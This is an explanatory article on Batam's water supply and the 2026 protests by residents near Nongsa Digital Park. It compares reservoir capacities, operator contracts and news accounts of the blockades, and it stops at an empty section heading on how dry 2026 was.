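# The 2026 protests over water and data centres in Batam, Indonesia

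## Where does Batam's water come from, and why was it short before 2026?

On 5 October 2026, dozens of residents of Nongsa, a district in the north-east of the Indonesian island city of Batam, blocked the road into Nongsa Digital Park, a technology park with several data centres. They were protesting because their neighbourhoods had gone without piped water for months. The residents blamed the data centres, while the authorities blamed drought, according to The Straits Times' *Batam residents protest against data centre expansion as water shortages worsen*.

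### An industrial island and its water authority

Batam lies in Indonesia's Riau Islands province, on the Strait of Malacca, 45 minutes by ferry from Singapore. It has about 1.3 million people (published counts range from 1.26 million to 1.38 million). Before the 1970s almost nobody lived there. *A Digital Boom in a Thirsty City*, Pratama's investigation for the Indonesian outlet Katadata, describes how President Soeharto's government cleared a forested island, with a handful of fishermen along its coast, to make room for industry. Batam now has 31 industrial parks, with shipyards, electronics plants and thousands of other factories. Once it became clear that an industrial town could not grow without a steady water supply, the government built reservoirs one at a time, starting with a dam that went into service in 1978.

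BP Batam, the government authority that runs Batam's free trade zone and seeks investors for it, is also responsible for the island's water. The city's mayor heads the authority ex officio. In its 2020 regulation on the drinking-water service, *Penyelenggaraan Pelayanan Sistem Penyediaan Air Minum*, BP Batam accepts responsibility for meeting residents' and industry's right to drinking water.

BP Batam leaves the daily running of the system to companies. For 25 years, until November 2020, the operator was Adhya Tirta Batam (ATB), a joint venture of an Indonesian contractor and Singapore's Sembawang Corporation. ATB counted 20,348 customers in 1996 and 289,815 in 2020, according to Fadli (2020), *BP Batam breaks promise, appoints private tap water firm*, in The Jakarta Post. BP Batam had pledged to return the service to public control when the contract ended, but instead it held a tender and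 chose another private company, Moya Indonesia, whose parent group is part of the billionaire Anthoni Salim's business empire. Suyono Saputro, an economics lecturer in Batam, argued at the time that a city-owned company would have kept water more affordable. Yudi Kurnain, a provincial legislator, argued that the law gives authority over drinking water to mayors and governors, and none to the head of BP Batam. ATB, one of the losing bidders, complained to the national competition commission.

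Moya's first contract covered only a six-month transition from 15 November 2020, according to Moya Holdings Asia's *Winner of Tender to Operate and Maintain a Water Supply System* (2020), a notice to the Singapore stock exchange. TribunBatam.id's *Official! BP Batam and PT Moya Manage Clean Water Provision* (2020) reports that the changeover took place at midnight and that BP Batam then posted 63 guards at the six treatment plants. In Ombudsman RI's *Layanan Air SPAM Batam Masih Buruk* (2026), the provincial office of Indonesia's ombudsman, the state body that hears complaints about public services, recalls two problems with the changeover, a freeze on new connections and a lawsuit over the handover of assets.

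The lasting arrangement dates from 2022. Warden, in *Moya wins tender to manage water system in Batam*, reports that Moya and the state-owned builder Pembangunan Perumahan won two 15-year contracts and set up two companies to carry them out. According to IDNFinancials, Moya holds 60 per cent of each company and the state builder 40 per cent. Air Batam Hulu (*hulu* means upstream) looks after the reservoirs, their catchments and the treatment plants. Air Batam Hilir (*hilir* means downstream), or ABH, runs the pipes from the plants' delivery points to the customers and is responsible for reducing leaks. Indonesian documents use the abbreviation inconsistently, and the ombudsman's article uses ABH for the upstream company and ABHi for the downstream one. When taps run dry, the upstream company is responsible if treated water is short, and ABH is responsible if pressure is low. Outsiders cannot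 check what either company must provide to the public, because BP Batam has never published the contracts. As of January 2026, it had not given them to the ombudsman either, despite a formal request.

### From rain to tap

All of Batam's natural fresh water comes from rain that falls on the island. Sudra Irawan, a geomatics researcher at Batam State Polytechnic, told Pratama that Batam has no major river and little groundwater. Because the island is small, its streams are short, and rain reaches the sea quickly unless a dam holds it back. The authorities have permanently banned wells because the groundwater is of poor quality, so a household whose tap runs dry has to use stored water, buy water or wait for a tanker.

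Batam's piped water starts as rain, which runs off the land around a reservoir (its catchment) and collects behind the dam. Intake pumps draw this raw water into a treatment plant (IPAM in Indonesian), which turns it into tap water. More pumps push the treated water through large mains to delivery points, where it enters ABH's network, which had more than 4,200 kilometres of pipe in 2022. The system needs electricity. During a power cut in October 2026, the plants could make only about 30 per cent of their usual output on generators, according to JawaPos.com's report *Listrik Padam di Batam, Produksi Air Bersih Hanya 30 Persen*.

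Nearly every account of Batam mentions six reservoirs, but the lists differ. BP Batam's *Batam Infrastructure*, an undated web page, names Duriangkang, Sei Ladi, Mukakuning, Sei Harapan, Nongsa and Piayu. Batam News Asia's *Batam Residents Threaten Election Boycott and Reservoir Occupation Over Chronic Water Shortage* (2024) lists Tembesi instead of Piayu. The second list is better, because Piayu is the site of a treatment plant that draws on the Duriangkang reservoir. The web page seems to list the six old treatment plants as reservoirs. Tembesi is a reservoir, but it came into use late. BP Batam began building it in 2014, and in 2021 left it out of the tender for the operating contract because it still had no treatment plant, as Ombudsman RI noted that year. By January 2026 the ombudsman counted seven working sources, the seventh on the neighbouring island of Rempang.

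Duriangkang is by far the largest of these reservoirs, and the city depends on it. In TribunBatam.id's *Keeping Water Supply to Customers, This Is What ATB Do* (2019), ATB said its main Duriangkang plant, with a capacity of 2,200 litres per second, provided nearly 70 per cent of the city's supply. Pratama puts the reservoir's share at 80 per cent. Plant capacities fit the lower figure better. Around 2020, the main plant and the smaller one at Piayu could together treat 2,425 of the island's 3,500 litres per second, or 69 per cent. In a tender document, *KAK Lelang Fisik DK5* (2024), BP Batam sought a contractor to add another 500 litres per second at Duriangkang, and the fifth Duriangkang plant was in service by October 2026. The Nongsa reservoir, by contrast, is a small lake that supplies homes in the villages that protested in 2026.

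### Two figures for the total supply

BP Batam's undated web page gives 3,487 litres per second for the whole system, or about 301 million litres a day. Pratama writes that the six reservoirs supply about 382 million litres a day, roughly a quarter more. The documents suggest that both figures are for what the plants could produce, and that one of them is out of date.

On the web page, 3,487 litres per second is labelled "total production capacity". That is almost exactly the 3,500 that Moya gave as the system's capacity when it took over in 2020, and slightly less than the 3,600 that Warden reported in 2022. The page's customer count, 317,000, is newer than either capacity figure, since Moya reported about 290,000 customers in 2020. BP Batam apparently updated the customer count but not the capacity. Pratama's figure also matches one in a notice of 11 March 2026, in which BP Batam (2026)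 put the "total available supply capacity" at 4,429 litres per second, or 382.7 million litres a day.

New plants explain the rise in capacity of about 940 litres per second between the two figures. A plant at Mukakuning with a capacity of 400 litres per second was being tested in September 2023 (Ferdian, 2023). The fifth Duriangkang plant adds 500, and the pumps at Tembesi can supply up to 51 million litres a day, or 590 litres per second, according to Pratama. These add up to 1,490 litres per second, well over 940, so either the 2026 total leaves something out or some plants cannot reach their nominal capacity. BP Batam's notice does not break down the total.

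The ombudsman's article of January 2026 comes closest to reporting actual production, with a figure of "around 4,200 litres per second", or about 363 million litres a day. The figure is rounded and not backed by a meter reading, but it is plausible because it is about 5 per cent below the stated capacity.

| Date | Source | Litres per second | Million litres a day | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
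| September 2020 | Moya Holdings Asia | 3,500 | 302 | capacity |
| 2022 | Warden | 3,600 | 311 | capacity |
| undated | BP Batam | 3,487 | 301 | capacity, probably an old figure |
| about 2025 | Pratama | 4,421 | 382 | "supply", in all likelihood capacity |
| January 2026 | Ombudsman RI | 4,200 | 363 | production, rounded |
| March 2026 | BP Batam | 4,429 | 383 | capacity |
| planned in March 2026 | BP Batam | 4,710 | 407 | capacity, forecast |

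Divided among 1.3 million people, 363 million litres a day would give each person about 280 litres, nearly three times the 100 litres that Pratama cites as the World Health Organization's guideline. Residents do not get all of it, because factories, shipyards and hotels draw on the same pipes and an unknown amount leaks away. By this measure, though, the island as a whole produced enough water for people to drink and wash. Explaining why some residents still went without requires looking at particular years and streets.

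### A lost reservoir and two droughts

Batam used to have another reservoir, Baloi. Its dam, built in 1977, was the first to go into service. It lay close to the growing city, and over the decades thousands of people settled around it without permits. Their waste filled the lake with detergents, and tests found cadmium, chromium and lead. In 2012 the authorities gave it up as a source of drinking water. Ariastuty Sirait, BP Batam's deputy for public services, told Pratama that she has not lost hope of reviving it, but this would mean moving the people who live there, and a plan to clear land elsewhere has already led to violence. In September 2023 residents of Rempang clashed with thousands of police and soldiers over a proposed industrial zone. Hendrik Hermawan, who founded the local environmental group Akar Bhumi, fears for the remaining reservoirs, many of which have damaged catchments.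 Around Tembesi, people keep fish cages and small farms inside the 500-metre strip where the rules forbid them, and Ariastuty says that pesticides and livestock waste are running into the reservoirs.

Rain is Batam's only source of water, so a long dry spell affects the whole island. In the 2015 drought, residents had to buy drinking water to bathe in, and some scooped water out of puddles. In May 2020, during the next drought, a BP Batam director told TribunBatam.id (2020) that rainfall had been below 2,000 millimetres a year for two years running. According to Pratama, the water in the Duriangkang reservoir fell to 2.7 metres below the spillway, the lip over which a full reservoir overflows. TribunBatam.id's *Water Treatment Plant of Tanjung Piayu Batam Threatened to Stop Operating* (2020) reports a drop of more than 3 metres at the Piayu intake in March.

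The depth mattered because an intake sits at a fixed height. If the water had fallen to 3.4 metres below the spillway, the Piayu plant would have had to stop, even with Duriangkang still far from empty. The city would then have lost 225 litres per second, or about 6 per cent of its capacity. ATB began rationing to delay this. BP Batam tried cloud seeding, scattering particles from aircraft to bring on rain, and its officials talked of making more use of treated waste water. They remained optimistic about the long term. TribunBatam.id's *Keep Water Supply Abundant Until 2045, BP Batam Reminds the Community* (2020) reports both that the six reservoirs were running low and that Batam would have abundant water at least until 2045.

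### The stress areas

Some neighbourhoods in Batam are short of water even in wet years. BP Batam calls them "stress areas", and they are at the weak ends of the network, where water arrives for a few hours a day or not at all. There were 14 under ATB. In January 2026 there were 18, according to Ombudsman RI's *Air Bersih Belum 24 Jam, Ombudsman Sebut Ada Kegagalan Sistem Pengelolaan* (2026), which attributes the increase to new housing and population growth.

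When a main is too narrow for the number of taps on it, customers near the pumps and on low ground draw water first, and too little pressure remains to carry it to houses further along or higher up. At night, when most taps are closed, the pressure recovers and water reaches those houses. Residents describe this pattern. Ariastuty told Pratama that water runs for only two hours a day on higher ground, and families in several districts sat up late to fill their buckets.

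Shortages extended beyond the 18 areas. In October 2022 the ombudsman's provincial office surveyed 540 people across the main island. *Hasil Survey Ombudsman RI Kepri* (Ferdian, 2022) reports that 85 per cent complained of not having water round the clock, which a 2015 government regulation requires the operator to provide. About a fifth had water for one to three hours a day, and another 38 per cent for four to six. These are residents' own estimates, not meter readings, but even if they considerably overstate the problem, a large part of the city would still have had only a part-time supply two years after the drought and two years into Moya's tenure.

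Many residents blame the change of operator for the shortages, but ATB had 14 stress areas too, and some of the neighbourhoods where residents were angriest had been short of water for most of the decade before it left. The ombudsman, Lagat Siadari, does say the public was more satisfied under ATB, which published its laboratory tests and monitored the network with remote sensors. BP Batam and its operator were still discussing such a monitoring system in March 2026.

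### The protests of September 2024

One of these neighbourhoods is Putra Jaya, a housing estate in the western shipbuilding district of Tanjung Uncang. On 18 September 2024 its residents took their complaint to BP Batam and blocked the roads to the shipyards, making thousands of workers late. Crowds then went into several yards to make the workers stop, and fought with security guards until the companies shut down for the day. *Ombudsman Kepri Respon Pemblokiran Jalan dan Sweeping Unjuk Rasa Pelayanan Air Buruk* (2024), a statement Ombudsman RI issued the next day, gives this account and reports that Lagat sympathised with the residents over the poor service and asked the police to act firmly against those who had blocked the roads.

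Batam News Asia, summarising a report in the newspaper Kompas, dates the shortage to 2012. One resident, Susilawati, recalled that until 2020 the taps trickled during the day and ran properly only at night, and that the service became even less reliable under Moya. Another, Suwarni, was spending more than a million rupiah a month on bought water, on top of a 60,000 rupiah bill for piped water that did not arrive. The protesters threatened to boycott the coming local elections and occupy the reservoirs.

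Fadli (2024), in *Batam residents stage protest over water distribution woes*, reports that Tumbur Hutasoit, a member of the city council, blamed BP Batam and ATB for planning badly when they laid the pipes in Tanjung Uncang. He said the pipes could not carry enough water for the residents and industries there. Tumbur also complained of high bills from a company he thought was not private. Moya's 60 per cent share suggests otherwise, and his mistake gives some idea of how hard it is in Batam to tell who is responsible for the water. ABH's director, Mujiaman Sukirno, promised the estate small booster pumps within a week to raise the low water pressure.

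Global Voices' *AI-ready data centers are booming in Indonesia but water woes loom* (2026) says that protesters in September 2024 demanded that the authorities deal with data centres reducing the local water supply, but the local reports do not support this. Neither Fadli nor the ombudsman nor Batam News Asia mentions data centres. The crowd blocked the gates of the shipbuilding industry, and the complaint was already twelve years old. Even Uba Ingan Sigalingging, the activist whom Global Voices quotes in support, speaks only of a "lottery" over which housing estate will be without water on a given day. Some protesters may have had data centres in mind, but Global Voices offers no evidence of it. It may have attributed to the September protest the concerns of another one three months later, when villagers from Teluk Mata Ikan, across from the Nongsa zone, gathered in front of the data centres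 there to ask why the water kept flowing to the park and not to them. The September protest belongs to the older history of bad pipes, and it should not count as evidence that data centres were already causing water shortages in Batam in 2024.

### The bill nobody paid

BP Batam estimated that repairs in the 18 stress areas would cost about 1.4 trillion rupiah (85 million US dollars), nearly three quarters of its annual budget. Ariastuty told Pratama that the authority had asked the national government for funding, but the request was rejected.

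A series of small repairs followed. In December 2025, BP Batam announced in *Overcoming Clean Water Supply Disruption in RW 01 Sengkuang* that it would connect one neighbourhood to a nearby high-pressure main with 140 metres of 63-millimetre pipe. Weeks later, people from the same district, Tanjung Sengkuang, were demonstrating. Their exchange with the heads of BP Batam grew so tense that Ombudsman RI's *Ombudsman Kritik BP Batam* (2026) rebuked the authority for poor communication. The mayor, Amsakar Achmad, conceded that Bengkong and Batu Ampar, two of the worst-served districts, would get no permanent solution soon, and gave lack of money as the main reason.

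By early 2026, BP Batam's officials no longer agreed on what was causing the shortages. In January, its deputy for public services maintained that the plants produced enough water and, in the ombudsman's reading, that the fault lay in the primary pipes, some too old and some too narrow. But on 16 February, Denny Tondano, who led the authority's water task force, said production capacity was "not yet sufficient" and that Batu Merah, Tanjung Sengkuang, Batu Ampar and Baloi were relying on tanker trucks as a result. His remarks appear in Batam News Asia's *Batam Water Crisis Persists As Several Areas Still Rely On Tanker Trucks* (2026).

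Both statements can be true. A system running at 95 per cent of its capacity has almost no spare water for a hot week or a broken pump, and shortages appear first at the ends of the weakest pipes. Lagat said production had grown, but more slowly than demand from new housing and industry. No one disputes that demand is rising, but his figure of about 20 per cent a year is hard to believe. It would double the city's needs in under four years, while the number of connections rose by less than a tenth between 2020 and BP Batam's latest count. In its March notice, BP Batam announced work to raise capacity to 4,710 litres per second and provide a stronger main for Tanjung Sengkuang, Bengkong and Batu Merah. It also promised to deal with the 18 areas in stages.

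## What happened in the protests of 2026?

People living beside Nongsa Digital Park had complained about it twice before 2026, first over mud and then over water.

### Mud and a leaking pipe in 2024

Teluk Mata Ikan is a fishing village across from the park, with a beach that attracts day visitors. In late 2023 earthworks began inside the park for the Indonesian communications ministry's national data centre. Residents said that by February 2024 soil from the site was washing into the sea. On 16 July village officials, provincial legislators and journalists visited and found yellow water and a muddy shore. Tempo's *Wisata Pantai Teluk Mata Ikan Batam Tercemar Proyek Pembangunan PDN Kominfo* (2024) reports that fishermen's incomes had fallen by up to 30 per cent since February, but gives no source for the figure. Andi Mazan, the head of the village's tourism group, said some visitors no longer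 wanted to swim. He had met the park's managers three times and found them responsive, but the mud kept coming. He said the village supported development in Nongsa but wanted the company to keep the soil out of the sea.

Nine days later, Nara Dew, a director of the company that manages the park, said the ministry had suspended the project halfway through the earthworks, leaving slopes that might slide. According to Tempo (2024), the company had dug a pond to hold back the mud and wanted the ministry to plant grass or shore up the slopes with stone. The villagers and the park's managers more or less agreed about the harm, which came from a state project, not one owned by a private data-centre company.

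The complaint about water came later that year. Muhammad Iwan, a 40-year-old villager, told Pratama that for about three months the taps ran for only a couple of hours a day. People stayed up late to collect water, and at the mosque there was too little to wash with before prayer. In mid-December dozens of villagers gathered in front of the data centres. The authorities blamed a technical fault in the pipes, and the supply returned to normal within days.

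Iwan believed officials had hurried because a dry village so close to the zone might put off investors. He was guessing at their motives, and a repair crew may simply have finished its work that week. Still, the villagers had seen months of shortage end within days of a protest at the park. This may help explain why people in Nongsa took their complaints there again in 2026, although BP Batam and its operating companies are responsible for the water.

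### August and September 2026

In January 2026, before the protests in Nongsa, people from Tanjung Sengkuang demonstrated over their dry taps. The city's leaders accused a protest coordinator of political motives. On 27 January Lagat, the ombudsman, objected that the leaders were changing the subject. He argued that people go into the streets when the formal channels for complaints are blocked (Ombudsman RI, 2026).

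By August people were protesting in Nongsa too, but there is little record of the first of these protests. The Jakarta Post's *Batam residents protest data centers amid water crisis* (2026), published on 24 September, mentions several protests over the previous two months but describes only the latest. *Locuitorii unei insule au luat cu asalt centrele de date*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's retelling of a BBC report, mentions protests in August and September but gives no dates or places. It is unclear how many people protested in August or what they asked for.

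A cut in the west of the island at the end of that month is better documented. Parts of Batu Aji, Sagulung and Marina went almost three days without water after an announcement on 27 August that a leaking pipe needed repair. Gardapublik.id's *TIGA HARI AIR TAK MENGALIR, OMBUDSMAN SOROTI PELAYANAN SPAM BATAM* (2026) reports that the water returned at about nine the next morning, ran for about two hours and stopped again. Residents complained that such cuts kept happening and that nobody seemed to have a clear way of dealing with them. These neighbourhoods are far from Nongsa Digital Park, so that summer's water cuts were not limited to the area around the park.

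The first protest with a firm date took place on Saturday 19 September. Hundreds of Nongsa residents, most of them housewives, went to the office that manages the special economic zone. The Jakarta Post writes that they "stormed" it, while *数据中心引发水荒 峇淡岛民抗议资源分配不公*, a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao, places them outside the building. In a video that circulated online, one protester said their homes no longer had water even for basic sanitation. The protesters asked why the zone's tenants still had plenty of water, and criticised the zone's managers and the city for doing nothing to ease the shortage.

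The water stopped the same day in Baloi Paradise and Anggrek Permai, two housing estates in the commercial district of Lubuk Baja, after a week of sharply reduced flow. It was still off on the Monday, when Denny Tondano, who had led BP Batam's water task force in February and was now its deputy for commercial affairs, told The Jakarta Post that his office was still looking for the cause.

Nara Dew, speaking for the park, had already told reporters that homes and data centres in Nongsa get their water from different reservoirs, and that household supply was outside the park's authority. On 21 September the local newspaper Batam Pos ran a special report. *Waduk Menyusut, Kebutuhan Air Tak Surut* (Ahmadi S, 2026) introduced it by describing the dry taps in people's homes and the shrinking Nongsa reservoir. Late that month the authorities told data-centre developers to build their own desalination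 plants. The order addressed future demand and could not restore household supply in the meantime.

### The blockade of 5 October

Two weeks later people were back at the park. *Kesulitan Air Bersih, Puluhan Warga Sambau Turun ke Jalan* (Widodo, 2026), published by Batam Pos on the morning of Monday 5 October, reported that dozens of residents of Sambau, the ward of Nongsa district that includes Teluk Mata Ikan, were protesting in front of it. They had gone several weeks without water. Most were housewives, and they banged on utensils they had brought from home, according to *Ledakan pusat data di Batam cetus persoalan bekalan air*, a report in Singapore's Malay-language newspaper, Berita Harian.

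Shortly after noon the newspaper published a second article, *Air Mati 3 Bulan, Warga Bakau Serip Bawa Galon dan Tutup Gerbang* (Widodo, 2026). It reported that residents of the village of Bakau Serip had brought large water bottles and closed the park's gate. They said their taps had been dry for three months and asked for the supply to return to normal.

The Jakarta Post gives the fullest account of the blockade. Dozens of residents blocked access to the park, while police and soldiers took up positions around it and diverted traffic. One protester, Andi Lalang, said that water had been short since construction of the data centre began, and that homes had gone without any for the past three to six months.

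The crowd agreed to leave after an official from BP Batam promised that piped water would return within two days and that six tanker trucks would supply the neighbourhoods until then. The newspaper does not give the size of the trucks. If each held 5,000 litres, the size Pratama uses for comparison, one round of deliveries would bring 30,000 litres, enough for 300 people for a day at 100 litres each, or 1,500 people at 20 litres each. The trucks could make several trips, but they could only be a stopgap.

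Nara Dew said the protest had also disrupted operations in the area and that international tenants were asking questions, according to *பாத்தாம்: நீர்ப்பற்றாக்குறை அதிகரிப்பு, தரவு நிலைய விரிவாக்க எதிர்ப்பு*, a report in Singapore's Tamil newspaper, Tamil Murasu. Nothing in the report suggests that a data centre had to shut down. But if Iwan was right that officials worry about what investors see, the protesters chose an effective location.

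### One protest or two?

A week later the BBC gave a rather different account in *The island where locals say data centres are taking their water*, dated 12 October according to the BBC's post in HuffPost Greece's *Δεν έχει τρέξει ούτε μία σταγόνα από τις βρύσες μας* (2026). TVN24's Polish retelling of the report, *Od trzech miesięcy ani jedna kropla nie płynie z naszych kranów*, says about 300 people entered the park with empty bottles and canisters, whereas The Jakarta Post reported that dozens of people blocked the entrance. Berita Harian's account also differs, treating the banging of utensils and the blockade as separate protests.

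The reported protests were most likely all one event. Bakau Serip is part of Sambau, so Widodo's two articles, published less than four hours apart, probably describe the same crowd, or two groups of neighbours who met at the same gate. The protesters in the BBC's report came from Bakau Serip, carried empty containers and had gone three months without water, as in Widodo's second article. *Na indonéském ostrově Batam se rozmáhají datová centra. Místním ale neteče voda*, a retelling on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, dates their entry to the beginning of October. The crowd may have grown during the morning, which would explain the different numbers, and the protesters could have both closed the gate and walked through it.

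The BBC was probably not describing 19 September, when hundreds of people went to the management office, because it reported the September protests as earlier events. A separate entry between 5 and 12 October is possible, but no local report describes one. The figure of 300 is less certain than the date. It is the BBC's estimate, and the outlets in several countries that repeated it all took it from the BBC.

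### Life without piped water

Residents reported being without water for weeks in Sambau, three months in Bakau Serip, and up to six months among Andi Lalang's neighbours. Sulastri, a 38-year-old shopkeeper, told the news agency AFP that the trouble had lasted a year and worsened in the last six months. Her account and several others appear in The Straits Times' *Can't cook or shower*. Houses on the same network can lose pressure at different times, so the differences do not necessarily mean that anyone was exaggerating. ETV Bharat's *Indonesian Residents Protest Over Smelly Water And Severe Water Shortage* (2026), a video from 4 November, shows the water meter at Sulastri's home registering no flow. This is the closest any of these accounts comes to a measurement, but it covers only one house at one moment.

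Dewi Susanti of Bakau Serip told the BBC that her husband had to stay awake all night to get water and then go straight to work in the morning. In Sambau, people fetched water by motorcycle in large jugs and containers. When the ombudsman's staff inspected an estate in Tiban Baru, elsewhere on the island, they found the taps completely dry. Until then, residents had been getting water only between one and five in the morning. The undated Ombudsman RI statement that reports this also quotes Lagat's complaint that ABH could take three or four days to respond to a telephone request for a tanker.

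When tankers did arrive, people complained about the water. Dewi called it dirty, cloudy and foul-smelling, and Sulastri called it "smelly" and "yellowish". They spoke to different news organisations, which makes the complaint more credible. But neither AFP nor the outlets that retold the BBC's report mention a laboratory test, so it is unclear whether the water was unsafe or only unpleasant. Sulastri washed her dishes with water from a plastic bottle, using as little as she could.

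Others went without water. Juniardi Adinda Sembiring Gurukinayan, a 54-year-old tradesman, sometimes skipped his shower, and he pointed out that nobody can cook rice or vegetables without water. Rahmat, a protester from Teluk Mata Ikan, said people there had to wash with seawater after using the toilet.

The shortage also cost residents money. Antena 3 quotes Dewi as saying that her family was spending its rice money on containers of water. Sulastri and many of her neighbours, who run small stalls, could no longer make ice cubes to sell.

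All this testimony comes from a handful of people, several of whom journalists met because they were protesting. Nobody has surveyed Nongsa as the ombudsman's office surveyed the main island in 2022, so the number of homes without water is unknown. But nobody disputes that many taps were dry. BP Batam acknowledged the cuts when it promised to end them, but rejected the residents' explanation for them.

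### What the protesters wanted

Most of the recorded demands were for water. On 5 October, residents of Bakau Serip wanted their normal supply back, and residents of Sambau wanted it back immediately. AFP journalists heard the same demand at a protest that month, where they also saw a police officer filling buckets that residents had brought to the park. One resident told the BBC that people were not asking for anything extravagant. *O insulă rămâne fără apă* (2026), a retelling by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that this resident also objected to investments worth billions while ordinary people suffered.

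Calls to stop building data centres are harder to find. The clearest comes from Marlinda, a woman who told the BBC that the authorities should approve no more construction and should come and see residents' struggles. She lives in Sei Beduk, a different district, according to *Bu ada yapay zeka veri merkezleri yüzünden susuz kaldı*, a retelling by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Neither that article nor iDNES.cz places her at a protest. The Straits Times headline that residents were protesting "against data centre expansion" went further than the demands reporters heard at the gate.

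Complaints about water and data centres overlapped. Juniardi said people in the district believed the shortages were connected with data centre construction, and Dewi remembered a reliable supply until the data centres came. Anyone who believed this and asked for water back was also asking the data centres to take less. But stopping construction was probably not the crowd's main aim, since people went home in return for six tankers and a promise about the taps. Juniardi told AFP that people had at first thanked God that industry was coming to Batam. Andi Mazan had taken a similar view of the mud in 2024, welcoming development but objecting to the damage.

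### After the promise

BP Batam's two-day deadline passed on Wednesday 7 October. By then water had returned to around 53 per cent of the affected areas, according to The Jakarta Post, which does not say who calculated the figure, how many areas there were or how many hours a day the water ran. Tamil Murasu says instead that those areas were getting 53 per cent of the water they were due, but it was drawing on The Jakarta Post's report, so the original version is the better guide. On either reading, BP Batam had kept only about half of its promise. A resident whom The Jakarta Post calls Juliardi Adinda, apparently the same tradesman who spoke to AFP, said that people would protest again if the problem continued.

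The shortage continued in October. On 10 October, *Krisis Air Bersih di Nongsa, Santri Ikut Terdampak* (Ahmadi S, 2026) reported that it was disrupting school life at Insan Cendekia, a state Islamic secondary boarding school. A power cut that month then disrupted water treatment plants, including the one in Nongsa, according to *Listrik Padam di Batam, Produksi Air Bersih Hanya 30 Persen*. On 13 October, BP Batam's Ariastuty Sirait advised customers to store enough water for their daily needs, though this was of little help to those whose taps were already dry.

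The authorities and companies answered the protesters mainly through the press. ABH told the BBC that it was working to improve the supply. BP Batam blamed the drought and denied that anyone was diverting household water to data centres. Neither BP Batam nor the economic affairs ministry, which regulates the park, replied to AFP's questions. Gaw Capital Partners, a Hong Kong investment firm that owns one of the park's data centres, said it was aware of residents' "distress and frustration" and mentioned cooling systems that reuse water. In the remarks AFP published, it did not offer the villages any immediate help.

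None of the accounts of the Nongsa protests mentions an arrest, and the only negotiation they describe is the roadside bargain of 5 October. The latest protest on record by early December was on Wednesday 25 November, seven weeks after BP Batam's deadline. Sultan (2026) reports in *Air Tak Mengalir Hampir Sepekan, Warga Teluk Mata Ikan Datangi Data Center* that hundreds of people from Teluk Mata Ikan went to the park after almost a week without water. This suggests that their taps had been running at least some of the time until mid-November, and had then failed again.

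## Why did the taps in Nongsa run dry?

The villages that protested get their water from the Nongsa reservoir, and in 2026 the reservoir fell too low to supply them. By mid-September its treatment plant was producing about half its normal output, and on 20 October BP Batam shut the plant down for five weeks. Broken pipes and a blackout caused further cuts, but residents were short of water before the first of these.

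### A falling reservoir

Batam is usually dry from the start of the year until April, according to Batam Pos' *Duriangkang Dulu dan Sekarang (6)* (2017). The first warning of 2026 came during this dry season. Batam News Asia's *Batam Declares Raw Water Crisis Ahead of Ramadan* (2026) reports that in February the main reservoirs were dropping by 2 to 3 centimetres a day. BP Batam estimated that without rain the Nongsa reservoir would last about two months, and Duriangkang just over five. The Nongsa plant was still running in August, so some rain must have fallen in between.

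It was not enough, and on 7 August *Waduk Nongsa Diambang Krisis* (Widodo, 2026) reported that the reservoir had dropped by more than 2 metres. Three days later, *Waduk Menyusut, Sumber Air Baru Dicari* (Widodo, 2026) put the drop at about 2.5 metres. ABH then announced a series of cuts in the plant's output to make the remaining water last. *Air Tersisa Dua Pekan* (Widodo, 2026) covers the cuts up to 8 September, and *Distribusi Air Nongsa Dipangkas Jadi 40 Liter per Detik* (Ahmadi S, 2026) covers the next one. The plant shut down and later restarted (Sultan, 2026, *Produksi IPAM Nongsa Baru 40 LPS, Distribusi Air Belum Normal*).

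| Date in 2026 | State of the reservoir | Plant output, litres per second | Million litres a day | People supplied at 100 litres each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal conditions | 10 m when full | 80–90 | 6.9–7.8 | 69,000–78,000 | Sultan, Widodo |
| 12 August | about 2.5 m down | 65 | 5.6 | 56,000 | Widodo, Widodo |
| 17 August | falling | 60 | 5.2 | 52,000 | Widodo |
| 24 August | falling | 50 | 4.3 | 43,000 | Widodo |
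| 8 September | 6.33 m, or 3.67 m down | 45 | 3.9 | 39,000 | Widodo |
| 18 September | falling | 40 | 3.5 | 35,000 | Ahmadi S |
| 20 October | too low to use | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sultan |
| 1 December | partly refilled | 40 at most | 3.5 | 35,000 | Sultan |

The level of 6.33 metres comes from BP Batam's records. The outputs are rates that ABH announced, not meter readings, and the last two numerical columns are simple conversions.

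Sources disagree on the plant's normal output. Hendrik Hermawan of the environmental group Akar Bhumi gave the optimum as 60 litres per second in *Air Baku Batam Defisit 141 Juta Meter Kubik, Bendungan Nongsa Susut* (Widodo, 2026). ABH's spokesman, Ginda Alamsyah, told Batam Pos that the plant was running at half its normal 80 litres per second, and the newspaper gives a normal range of 80 to 90. The higher range is probably right, because 60 was the rate in the third week of August, after the cuts had begun.

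At 40 litres per second, the plant was producing 40 to 50 litres per second less than normal, a shortfall of 3.5 to 4.3 million litres a day. BP Batam promised six trucks on 5 October, but replacing even the smaller amount by road would take about 700 tanker loads of 5,000 litres every day.

The number of customers affected can only be estimated. The plant normally produces about 2 per cent of the island's total capacity, which BP Batam (2026) gave as 4,429 litres per second. Batam had 342,253 registered water customers on 31 January, so 2 per cent of them would be between 6,000 and 7,000 connections. The true number could well be lower, since a hotel counts as one customer but uses far more water than a house. In Batam Pos' *Malam Ini, Pelanggan ATB di Nongsa Diimbau Menampung Air* (2017), the previous operator, ATB, said the plant served several beach resorts, a marina, a ferry terminal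 and the police headquarters, as well as Sambau and Teluk Mata Ikan.

### Two forecasts

The Nongsa reservoir fell to dead storage, the water that a plant's intake cannot reach, on 20 October. Much of its bed had been bare for weeks, and a press photograph taken on 8 September shows a journalist walking across the cracked mud. At the Duriangkang reservoir, dead storage was 25 million of the total 78 million cubic metres in 2017, according to Batam Pos.

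That week Widodo reported an estimate that the reservoir had about two weeks of water left, but the water lasted six. Two weeks at 45 litres per second comes to about 54 million litres. If the plant kept to its announced rates, it drew nearly three times that much before it closed. Either the estimate was too low or some rain reached the reservoir. Batam Pos reported rain on 12 October, after residents had held an Islamic prayer for it.

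The second forecast came from Akar Bhumi, a local environmental group. In mid-October TRT Haber's *Endonezya’da veri merkezleri su krizinin odağında* cited the group's simulations, in which the reservoir could dry up within a month without rain. The group's name comes from Mediafax, which drew on the BBC. The plant stopped on 20 October, eight days after the BBC published its report.

The warning was sound, but it is hard to judge how good the simulation was because neither outlet explains what data Akar Bhumi used or when it ran the model. It is also unclear whether "dry" meant an empty lake or only one too low for the pumps. The operator already knew of the danger, as Ginda had said on 20 September that the reservoir might become unusable if the decline continued.

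### How dry was 2026?

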